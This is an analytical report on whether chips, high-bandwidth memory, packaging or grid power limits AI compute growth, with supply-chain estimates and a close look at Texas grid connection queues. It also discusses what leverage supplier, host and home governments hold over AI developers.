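# Power, chips, memory and skilled labour: which one limits AI growth in each country, and what leverage that gives governments over developers

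## What does it mean for one input to limit AI growth?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic these models require. Data centres house thousands of these chips, which need memory, electricity and skilled workers to run. *AI chips*, an index of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that newly sold AI computing capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024. Factories, power grids and labour markets do not all expand that fast, and the slowest of them limits how quickly usable compute can grow.

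People often confuse two questions: which input limits AI growth in a given country, and whether a government can use an input to change what an AI developer does. An input can be extremely scarce without giving any government leverage over developers.

### From a design to a working data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which turns silicon wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

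Logic dies need a fast supply of data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, while a calculation uses a few. So designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die. HBM is stacked DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM.

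Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin silicon layer full of wiring. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of supply-chain chokepoints, estimates that TSMC does roughly 90% of this work worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before, so the HBM must arrive by then. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100.

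The chips then go into servers. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. This calculation comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware. The servers need a finished building with transformers and cooling, and the building needs a grid connection. Grid operators call such a site a large load, meaning a very large electricity customer. It may have to wait in an interconnection queue while engineers study whether the grid can supply it. Finally, a crew has to install and test everything.

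In *Counting Real AI Capacity*, Bajarin (2026) counts a data centre's capacity only when all of these inputs reach the same site at about the same time. Bajarin is an industry analyst and the rule suits investors, but it is also useful here because companies tend to include chips on order or planned megawatts in the capacity they announce.

### The smallest ceiling

Each input puts a ceiling on how much compute can go into service. The lowest ceiling wins. The input behind it is the binding constraint: its shortage sets total output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. In symbols,

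working compute = min(chips, memory, powered buildings).

We can measure each input in an invented country by the gigawatts of AI chips it could support. The country can get enough logic dies and packaging for 12 gigawatts and enough HBM for 10, but it has buildings with power and staff for only 8, so it ends up with 8 gigawatts of working compute. The table shows what happens when these limits rise.

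| Change | Chips | Memory | Powered buildings | Working compute | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | Buildings |
| 2 more of chips | 14 | 10 | 8 | 8 | Buildings |
| 2 more of memory | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | Buildings |
| 1 more of buildings | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Buildings |
| 5 more of buildings | 12 | 10 | 13 | 10 | Memory |
| 5 more of buildings, 3 more of memory | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | Chips |

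At first, extra chips or memory add no compute. Each of the first two gigawatts of new buildings adds a gigawatt of compute, but the next three add none, because memory has become the limit. Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input its shadow price. In this example, the shadow price starts at one for buildings and zero for every other input, then falls to zero for buildings once they reach 10 gigawatts.

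The input that limits AI chip production has changed over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit during 2025. Epoch AI expects the supply of logic dies to tighten over the next few years.

The model is stricter than reality because companies can usually substitute a little between inputs, so the zeros in the table mean "not much, for now". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that whether one input can hold back output depends on how far the inputs complement each other. According to Epoch AI, leading AI chips deliver about 40% more computation per watt each year. A company limited to 8 gigawatts can therefore get more compute from the same electricity by replacing old chips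 with new ones, though it has to buy more chips and memory.

The input that limits AI growth in one country may not be the one that limits it worldwide, because chips and memory trade across borders while buildings, grid connections and most of the workforce stay where they are. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls memory the binding constraint, citing the International Energy Agency's view that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will last at least to the end of 2027. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) argues that the limit is moving to power and sites. Both could be right, since memory can cap the number of AI chips in the world while electricity caps how many of them one country can run. The chips that country cannot use then go to another one, so its own growth slows but the world's may not.

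### How to recognise the binding input

Nobody publishes the ceiling that each input puts on AI growth, so analysts have to infer it. Development economists have the same problem when they ask what holds back a poor country, and *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out a method for it. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists the method's four signs. A constraint is probably binding if its shadow price is high, if output changes when the constraint does, if people try to get round it, and if those who need little of the scarce input do well. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani) adds a warning that applies to much of the writing on AI bottlenecks. Constraints have to be compared with one another, so proof that memory is scarce does not show that it is scarcer than electricity.

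The most quoted sign that an input is limiting AI growth is a jump in its price. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped rose only about 4% in the quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers paid far more for hardly any more memory, as happens when supply cannot grow to meet demand. But price growth can slow while supply is still limited. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that price growth had slowed sharply even though the shortage was getting worse and manufacturers were still restricting shipments.

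Price is a better guide to whether an input limits AI growth than share of spending is. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, but those shares partly reflect rising prices. A cheap input can also stop production. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives the example of a low-cost chemical that has to meet extreme purity standards and that customers take a long time to approve.

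Sold-out capacity is not conclusive evidence that an input limits AI growth. Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 output by August 2026. But such orders partly reflect fear of a future shortage, which leads buyers to order early and order more than they need. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four biggest US designers of AI chips took about 38% of the world's HBM, which Epoch AI connects with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of US export controls (laws that bar or license sales to listed countries or buyers). A customer who can pay more may also be able to get capacity at a full factory. TSMC's advanced logic lines were busy throughout 2024 and 2025, yet AI chip designers could have got more of their output by outbidding the makers of phones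 and PCs.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. It infers that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. That inference is reasonable but needs other evidence, because manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost exclusively for AI, so AI's share would be close to 100% even in a glut. The high share does show that AI chipmakers had almost no other buyers to outbid, and that more AI chips had to wait for new production lines. The estimates are also less certain than they look, since Epoch AI derives chip volumes from company revenues and assumed prices.

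A lead time suggests that an input is limiting growth when it lengthens well beyond the time production takes. Turning a logic die into a shipped chip takes sixteen weeks, for example, so a buyer who orders sixteen weeks ahead loses nothing. Even when lead times do lengthen, a queue can overstate demand, as a grid queue does if one project applies at several sites.

The most direct sign that one input is limiting growth is that other inputs sit idle. In the invented country, 2 gigawatts of finished AI chips would sit in warehouses because there were too few powered buildings. Real companies rarely disclose idle stock, and some of it is normal. Nvidia and AMD, for example, hold parts and finished chips in anticipation of demand. A shortage can also leave no idle stock, because a company that knows its building will be late may postpone its chip order.

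### Less, or later?

A shortage can mean that the supply of an input stays below demand year after year, which lowers total output for as long as the gap lasts. It can also mean that the full supply arrives late, in which case output follows the same path but some months later.

When compute grows this fast, a delay and a one-off loss look alike on any given day. If a country's compute doubles every nine months, a delay of *d* months leaves it with 2^(−*d*/9) of the compute it would have had. A three-month delay therefore reduces compute by about 21%, and a nine-month delay halves it. Similarly, a one-off loss of 20% sets the country back by roughly three months. Under a fixed cap, however, the country never catches up, and the shortfall grows. If powered buildings stay at 8 gigawatts while demand doubles from 8 to 16 and then to 32, half the demand is unmet after nine months and three quarters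 after eighteen.

Shortages of most of these inputs delay growth without capping it, though a long delay can look like a cap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a memory shortage can last for years and still end. They judged in February 2026 that neither chips nor energy was likely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment held up. They based this partly on an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. A company of that size can keep growing through a shortage by taking a larger share.

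### Which government, and with what hold?

Suppose a US developer runs its models in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, on chips from Taiwan with South Korean memory. Taiwan and South Korea are supplier states, where companies make the inputs. The Emirates is the host state, where the data centre stands, and the United States is the home state, where the developer is based. Each government has a different kind of leverage over the developer. A supplier state can block future shipments but has little direct power over chips already running abroad. The host state can cut off the data centre's electricity at short notice. The home state can give orders to the company, wherever its servers are.

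One government can have several of these roles. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where Nvidia and most developers of the leading models are also based.

Leverage is a government's ability to change a developer's conduct by granting, delaying, attaching conditions to or withholding an input. An input offers leverage if it passes two tests. The government must be able to see where the input is, how much there is and who uses it, and it must be able to withhold the input from one developer or one use without cutting off everybody else.

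*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that compute is relatively easy to monitor and to withhold. A large AI cluster is hard to miss, and inspectors can count its chips and measure their performance. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which is impossible with a published algorithm, as the US government found when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Having few companies in the supply chain makes both monitoring and withholding easier. But an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models run there. Skilled people are much harder to monitor and withhold. There is no unit for comparing their talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to them, though it can grant or refuse visas.

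A case can also meet one test and fail another. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, call the power to collect information a "panopticon" effect and the power to cut others off a "chokepoint" effect, and they find cases where a state has only the first. In financial messaging between banks, the United States and its allies could both collect information and shut other countries out. On the internet, the United States could oblige the big hub companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them exclude another state. A government therefore needs the legal power to use an input as well as physical control of it.

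A government that restricted the supply of ordinary DRAM to slow an AI developer would also hurt carmakers, medical device makers, telecoms companies and others that depend on it. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that US trade associations for these industries asked the Trump administration for help with the memory shortage in June 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has few buyers outside AI, so restricting it would do much less harm to other industries.

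Scarcity still affects how much a restriction reduces compute. In the invented country, a government that controls powered buildings reduces working compute with the first gigawatt it withholds. A government that controls logic dies has to withhold a third of them, taking the supply from 12 gigawatts to 8, before compute starts to fall. But withholding all of them would reduce compute to zero, even though logic dies are the country's most plentiful input.

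## How far do memory and chip packaging limit the world's supply of AI chips?

A global shortage of logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging holds back every country that buys AI chips. In 2025, supply was limited first by packaging and then by memory. In 2026, advanced logic dies also became scarce, and memory remained just as scarce. AI chip production is still growing quickly, but more slowly than buyers want.

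### Who used the components in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but about 12% of advanced logic dies. No supplier publishes these shares, so Epoch AI derived them from company accounts, analysts' reports and its own assumptions.

They first estimated how much of each component the world made. For logic dies, they divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes, the generations that AI chips then used, by an estimated price per wafer. They scaled the result up because TSMC has about 90% of the market, and got 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so they drew a straight line between outside estimates for the end of each year and got 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. They measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the whole market, and got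 $31.6 billion.

The researchers calculated how much the four designers used by multiplying the number of chips each company sold by the components in each chip, allowing for dies that fail. They added the parts and unsold chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, because those had used factory capacity too.

The researchers shifted the supply window back by 16 weeks for logic dies and 8 weeks for memory and packaging, so that supply and use covered the same production run. They compared the chips of 2025 with logic dies from September 2024 to August 2025, and with memory and packaging from November 2024 to November 2025. The shift matters because CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Without the shift, the researchers would have counted late-2025 capacity that went into chips for 2026, which would have understated the designers'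 share.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, including wafer prices, failure rates and the lags, so the researchers gave each one a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from every range, favouring those near the most likely one, and calculates the shares. The published figures are the median result and the range that holds 90% of the results.

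That range probably understates the uncertainty. The simulation picked each value independently, so errors tended to cancel out, whereas real errors may all be in the same direction. It also didn't test some assumptions, including that half of Nvidia's and AMD's unfinished chips already had their memory. The HBM total depends on one seller's view of the market. The estimates also leave out stocks at Google and Amazon, which probably makes the designers' shares a little too low. But these problems are small compared with the gap between 12% and 90%, which would close only if the logic figure were wrong by a factor of seven.

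To make 25% more chips, the four designers would have needed 15% of logic dies instead of 12%, and they could have got the extra 3 percentage points by outbidding phone and PC makers. But they would also have needed over 112% of packaging capacity, up from 90%, which was impossible until TSMC built new lines. HBM supply would have limited them in the same way.

Changes in these shares over time are better evidence of scarcity than their levels. In quarterly data, Epoch AI finds that the four designers took nearly all CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, then 80–85% after TSMC expanded, so packaging became less scarce. Their share of HBM rose, and they used almost all of it in the second half of 2025. Some of that rise came from US export controls, which removed Chinese buyers from the market. But major customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix,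 including the lithography machines, which suggests that they can't easily buy the HBM they need.

### Logic dies became scarce in 2026

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, at about the same time. They estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

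If AI companies use 60% of TSMC's N3 output, they can make 25% more chips by taking wafers from phones and PCs, but if they use 86%, the same increase would require more wafers than TSMC can make. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. TSMC cannot add N3 lines quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand.

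In November 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, estimated the company's advanced capacity was roughly three times short of what major customers planned to use. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its N3 (3nm) capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 but still could not meet demand. TechNode expected N3 prices to rise 15% in the second half of the year.

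Packaging is harder to judge. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that it was "tight but easing", partly because Intel and others offer alternatives to TSMC's CoWoS. But in July, TSMC's chief executive, Wei, told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival technology (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei has good reason to talk up demand, but his willingness to see customers use a competitor makes the claim more credible. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both logic and packaging.

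Different people in the industry name memory, logic dies and packaging as the bottleneck, and they may all be nearly right, because suppliers plan around one another. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for logic dies it cannot make, so it sizes its packaging capacity to match its logic die output. This brings the limits on production close together, so a larger supply of any one component adds only a few chips before another runs short.

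### Why HBM takes so many wafers

HBM is made from DRAM on the same kind of wafer as ordinary memory, but each wafer yields far fewer bits. Manufacturers stack the memory dies and connect them through vertical holes filled with metal, which take up room that could hold memory cells. The circuits for HBM's 1,024 simultaneous data connections, or 2,048 in the new HBM4 generation, also take up space. Stacking adds waste because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of bonding properly, only about 89% of stacks would work.

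Making 100 bits of current HBM means giving up about 300 bits of ordinary memory, according to a Micron executive cited in TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). The executive expected this three-to-one ratio to rise to nearly four to one with HBM4E, the generation due in 2027. TrendForce (2025) had already reported an estimate of four to one.

If HBM takes a share *w* of all DRAM wafers and needs *r* times the area per bit, then

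HBM's share of bits = (*w*/*r*) / (*w*/*r* + 1 − *w*).

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) puts *w*, the share of wafers that go to HBM, at 22% for the end of 2026. If an ordinary wafer yields three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, then 22 HBM wafers yield as many bits as 7.3 ordinary ones. The other 78 of every 100 wafers are ordinary, so HBM's share of all bits is 7.3/85.3, or about 9%, which matches TrendForce's own estimate. The calculation also matches well for 2027 but less well for 2025, when TrendForce's figures imply a ratio of about 2.5 rather than 3.

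| End of year | HBM's share of wafers (TrendForce) | HBM's share of bits at three to one | HBM's share of bits (TrendForce) | Implied area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 6.8% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 8.6% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 12.5% | 13% | 2.9 |

AI chips cause shortages of memory they do not use, because their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up wafers that could otherwise make ordinary DRAM. HBM also yields fewer bits per wafer, so with 22% of wafers going to HBM, the world gets about 15% fewer bits than if all the wafers made ordinary DRAM. If HBM's share rises to 30% and nobody adds wafers, the output of ordinary DRAM falls by a tenth.

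### How much growth does the memory allow?

The same figures give a rough idea of how fast AI chip production can grow. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a blog post and not a strong source, puts growth in total DRAM output in 2026 in the mid-teens. If output grows at a similar rate in 2027, say 15%, and HBM rises from 9% to 13% of all bits, HBM supply grows by about two thirds in a year.

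Growth of two thirds a year in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is very fast for a factory product, but AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, or growing about 150% a year. To sustain that pace with two thirds more memory each year, designers would have to get about 50% more computation out of each gigabyte every year. Recent chips have been carrying more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, and TrendForce expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have 384 in 2027. If memory per chip rose by that proportion across all AI chips, two thirds more HBM would be enough for only about 25% more chips, though each one would be more powerful.

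Memory makers could switch more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but lately they have had less reason to. They set HBM prices once a year, while other DRAM prices change every quarter and have risen sharply. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of HBM has earned less than a wafer of standard server memory since the first quarter of 2026. AI chip designers therefore have to bid against buyers of server memory for wafers. TrendForce expected HBM prices for 2027 to rise to several times their earlier level, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast for HBM4 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, 288 gigabytes would cost between about $6,900 and $12,700.

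Weak sales of phones and PCs would also free some wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall by 10–15%, which would release about half as much.

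### How bad the shortage is

DRAM makers' revenue grew 3.6-fold in nine months, mostly because of higher prices. It rose from $53.58 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

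These figures mainly measure ordinary memory, though people often cite them as proof of an HBM shortage. Evertiq attributes the third-quarter rise in contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers, mostly to extra orders from US cloud companies for standard server memory. AI may be behind many of those orders. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) connects them with AI agents, which also run on general-purpose servers. Because ordinary DRAM and HBM compete for wafers, the price of one is evidence about the other, but only indirectly.

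HBM sales are more direct evidence of a shortage. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron had allocated all its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025 and expected supply to stay short well beyond 2026. CSIS reports that SK Hynix sold its whole 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for its main memory products. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers, including Samsung, as effectively sold out.

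Memory is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. The late 2025 share for memory could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the cost estimates all pushed it the same way. Some of the rise comes from chips that carry more memory, so it does not measure scarcity, but memory's large share of costs means that memory makers now have a large influence on what an AI chip costs.

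Price rises slowed towards the end of 2026. TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter prices would rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% with HBM included. Evertiq gives two reasons for the slowdown. Long-term contracts with price ceilings now cover nearly half of the memory that customers buy, and PC and phone makers can hardly pay more. Neither has much to do with better supply. Supply forecasts also conflict. TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, while Han's industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to cut supply by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Both can be true only if the cuts fall on some customers and not others, which would fit the way manufacturers have favoured data centres.

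Memory makers' preference for AI customers has already hurt other industries. US trade associations that appealed to the Trump administration in June 2026, including some that represent retailers, blamed AI data centres for tighter supply and higher costs. In TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026), the forecast for smartphone production in 2026 went from 0.1% growth to a 7% fall by mid-January, and the forecast for laptop shipments went from 1.7% growth to a 5.4% fall. Memory's share of the component cost of a game console rose from about 15% to 23–42%. TrendForce also expected the cheapest phones to go back to 4 gigabytes of memory.

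New factories will not add much supply before 2027. CSIS puts the cost of a memory factory at $15–20 billion. SK Hynix has brought forward a plant called M15X, but Borecraft reports that it will start with only 10,000 wafers a month. Borecraft expects Micron's first new factory in Idaho in 2027 at the earliest and Samsung's P5 factory in 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding too. For logic dies, 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and an extra N3 factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

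### Is this an ordinary price cycle?

Memory has been through booms before, in which high prices led manufacturers to build factories and prices collapsed when the factories opened together. A sceptic could see 2026 as another such peak, made higher by customers ordering more than they need. The last big upswing, from 2016 to 2018, also came from demand for servers and lasted about nine quarters, according to TrendForce. The present one began in the third quarter of 2025, so if it lasts as long, it will end in the third quarter of 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year.

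Some evidence suggests that demand is inflated. 蘇 reports that PC makers kept buying memory in late 2026, despite weak sales, because they expected a worse shortage in 2027. OpenAI reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, but these agreements reserve capacity that it may never fully use. TSMC's Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several AI companies each plan to win the same market, their combined orders will exceed what that market can support.

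TSMC therefore discounts what its customers ask for. Its staff check whether the data centres for its chips are actually being built, and by October it had sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and construction. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that TSMC's own, lower estimate of demand still exceeded supply, and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC profits when people believe this, but it is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and would lose heavily if it were wrong.

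The rental market for AI chips suggests that companies are not hoarding them, and this evidence does not depend on TSMC. Chiam and colleagues found in March 2026 that rents were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, and that every smaller cloud company they asked had already rented out its capacity. Hoarding would have left many chips idle and pushed rents down. Double ordering is also unlikely to have inflated Epoch AI's figures for 2025 much, because they are based on chips sold rather than ordered, though they include some stock.

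Earlier fears of an HBM glut proved wrong. TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns* reported a TrendForce forecast that HBM would reach 10% of DRAM output in 2025. TrendForce now puts the share at 8% for the end of that year.

The shortage is real, but it could still end the way earlier ones did. The sceptics are probably right that some orders for ordinary DRAM are precautionary and that prices will stop climbing in 2027. Memory may stay expensive even so, because TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported by EconoTimes, add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. If demand for ordinary memory collapsed, manufacturers would have spare wafers for HBM, and AI chip designers would be among the first to benefit. They would then need more logic dies, and their customers would need more buildings and electricity to run the extra chips.

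## Is electricity the limit in the United States?

Many American data centres have to wait for electricity, in some regions for years. But these delays do not prove that electricity is what limits AI growth in the country as a whole, because developers can move to another region or generate their own power. The length of the connection queues, the most quoted evidence of a power shortage, is easy to misread.

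### How a data centre gets connected

A developer applies for a connection through the local utility, and the regional grid operator adds the request to its plans. The two most important operators here are the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), whose grid supplies 90% of the state's electricity, and PJM, whose grid is the largest in the US and stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina.

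Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the steps for connecting a new customer, which are much the same on every major grid. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new customer added. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to continue. The engineers then design the physical connection and quote a price for it. If the developer accepts, both sides sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building.

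When grid operators study projects one at a time, each study assumes that earlier projects in the queue will be built, along with their grid upgrades. If one of those projects withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies of later projects. In an extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started operating. Grid operators have therefore begun to study projects in groups.

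Texas adopted group studies for large loads in June 2026. The first round, Batch Zero, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. Each project will get a yearly allocation of megawatts for 2028 to 2032 and a statement of what it must pay, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate. Developers must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site.

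According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), many projects that enter the batch with completed studies keep the capacity those studies gave them, as "base load". The others are "studied load" and share whatever else the grid can reliably carry. One site can fall into both groups. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* reports that Core Scientific conditionally kept the 300 megawatts it already had in Pecos, while another 300 megawatts there must wait for the study.

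Power plants and large loads wait in separate queues, which people often confuse. In Texas, the two queues were almost the same size in June 2026, with 463 gigawatts of power plants and 474 gigawatts of large loads waiting. The widely quoted wait of 55 months is the median for power plants in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. For large loads, *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist) reports a worst case of up to seven years in some regions. The power plant queue also affects data centres indirectly, because it delays the new supply they would use.

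### Why so many requests come to nothing

Joining the queue for a grid connection has cost developers almost nothing, and operators have handled requests in the order they arrived. Developers therefore have good reason to apply in several places and see which utility answers first. Some apply before they have a customer. Long waits lead to more applications, because developers who cannot predict the cost or date of a connection apply for extra ones as insurance. Those extra applications then lengthen the wait.

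Duplicate requests are hard to spot. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* notes that large loads do not face the standard disclosure rules that apply to power plants. A Texas law told the state's utility regulator to make large customers disclose whether they have similar requests under review elsewhere in the state, and gave it until December 2026 to write the rules. ERCOT's queue also includes projects that have not yet supplied enough information for it to begin a review (ERCOT, 2026).

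### How to discount the Texas total

By October 2025, data centres had asked to connect 143.5 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, where the record peak was then 85.9 gigawatts. By June 2026, requests from all large users totalled 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Actual demand has grown far more slowly. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, puts the new record at 91.1 gigawatts, on 22 July 2026. Connecting the whole queue would add more than five times that much demand.

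ERCOT's recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its electricity production in six years. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT itself says these forecasts are wrong because of the large number of data centre requests.

A simple way to discount the queue is to apply a past withdrawal rate. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of connection requests submitted since 2000. If they withdrew the same share of the Texas queue, 133 gigawatts would remain. That is still implausibly high, given that Epoch AI and an energy research institute projected that AI would need about 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030. The 72% probably describes power plants, since their records go back much further, and the large-load queue seems to contain an even greater share of projects that will never be built.

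It is better to sort the queue by how far each project has got. In April, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 gigawatts of large loads:

| Stage, April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Only 7% of the total, or 31 gigawatts, had got through the studies. To estimate how much will eventually be built, we can assume that this will include all of the approved load, three quarters of the load with finished studies, 28% of the load under review and 5% of the rest. That gives about 68 gigawatts, or 15% of the total. The 28% is based on the withdrawal rate, but the other shares are guesses. Raising the last one from 5% to 15% would add 32 gigawatts.

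Requests to Oncor, a large Texas utility, appear to need a similar discount. According to Utility Dive, Oncor had 298 gigawatts of requests in mid-2026 but included only 127 gigawatts in the forecast it sent to ERCOT, and 44 gigawatts, also 15% of requests, qualified for Batch Zero. Even 44 gigawatts is a generous estimate of what will be built, since Oncor's $47.5 billion investment plan did not yet include any spending on that capacity.

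Signed agreements and building work are stronger evidence that a project will be built than a place in a study. ERCOT can ask developers in Batch Zero for land agreements, construction contracts and purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times. A developer who has paid for transformers at one site is unlikely to be keeping that site as a backup for another.

### Is Texas short of electricity?

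Texas had plenty of generation in the summer of 2026. During July's record peak, wholesale prices in the north of the state stayed below $30 per megawatt-hour, according to S&P Global, compared with nearly $2,400 during the August 2023 peak. Solar farms were producing almost 29 gigawatts, and batteries were charging at an hour when supply would normally be tightest. This may not last, as ERCOT has forecast that supply will fall short of demand in the summer of 2028.

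Some data centres also had permission to use more electricity than they were using. By June, ERCOT had approved 8.9 gigawatts of large loads to switch on, but their highest use that month added up to 4 gigawatts. The gap shrinks to about 3 gigawatts if we count each site's highest use ever. Data centres fill up in stages, so some of this gap is normal. But the grid connection cannot have been limiting those sites. They may have been waiting for servers, builders or customers.

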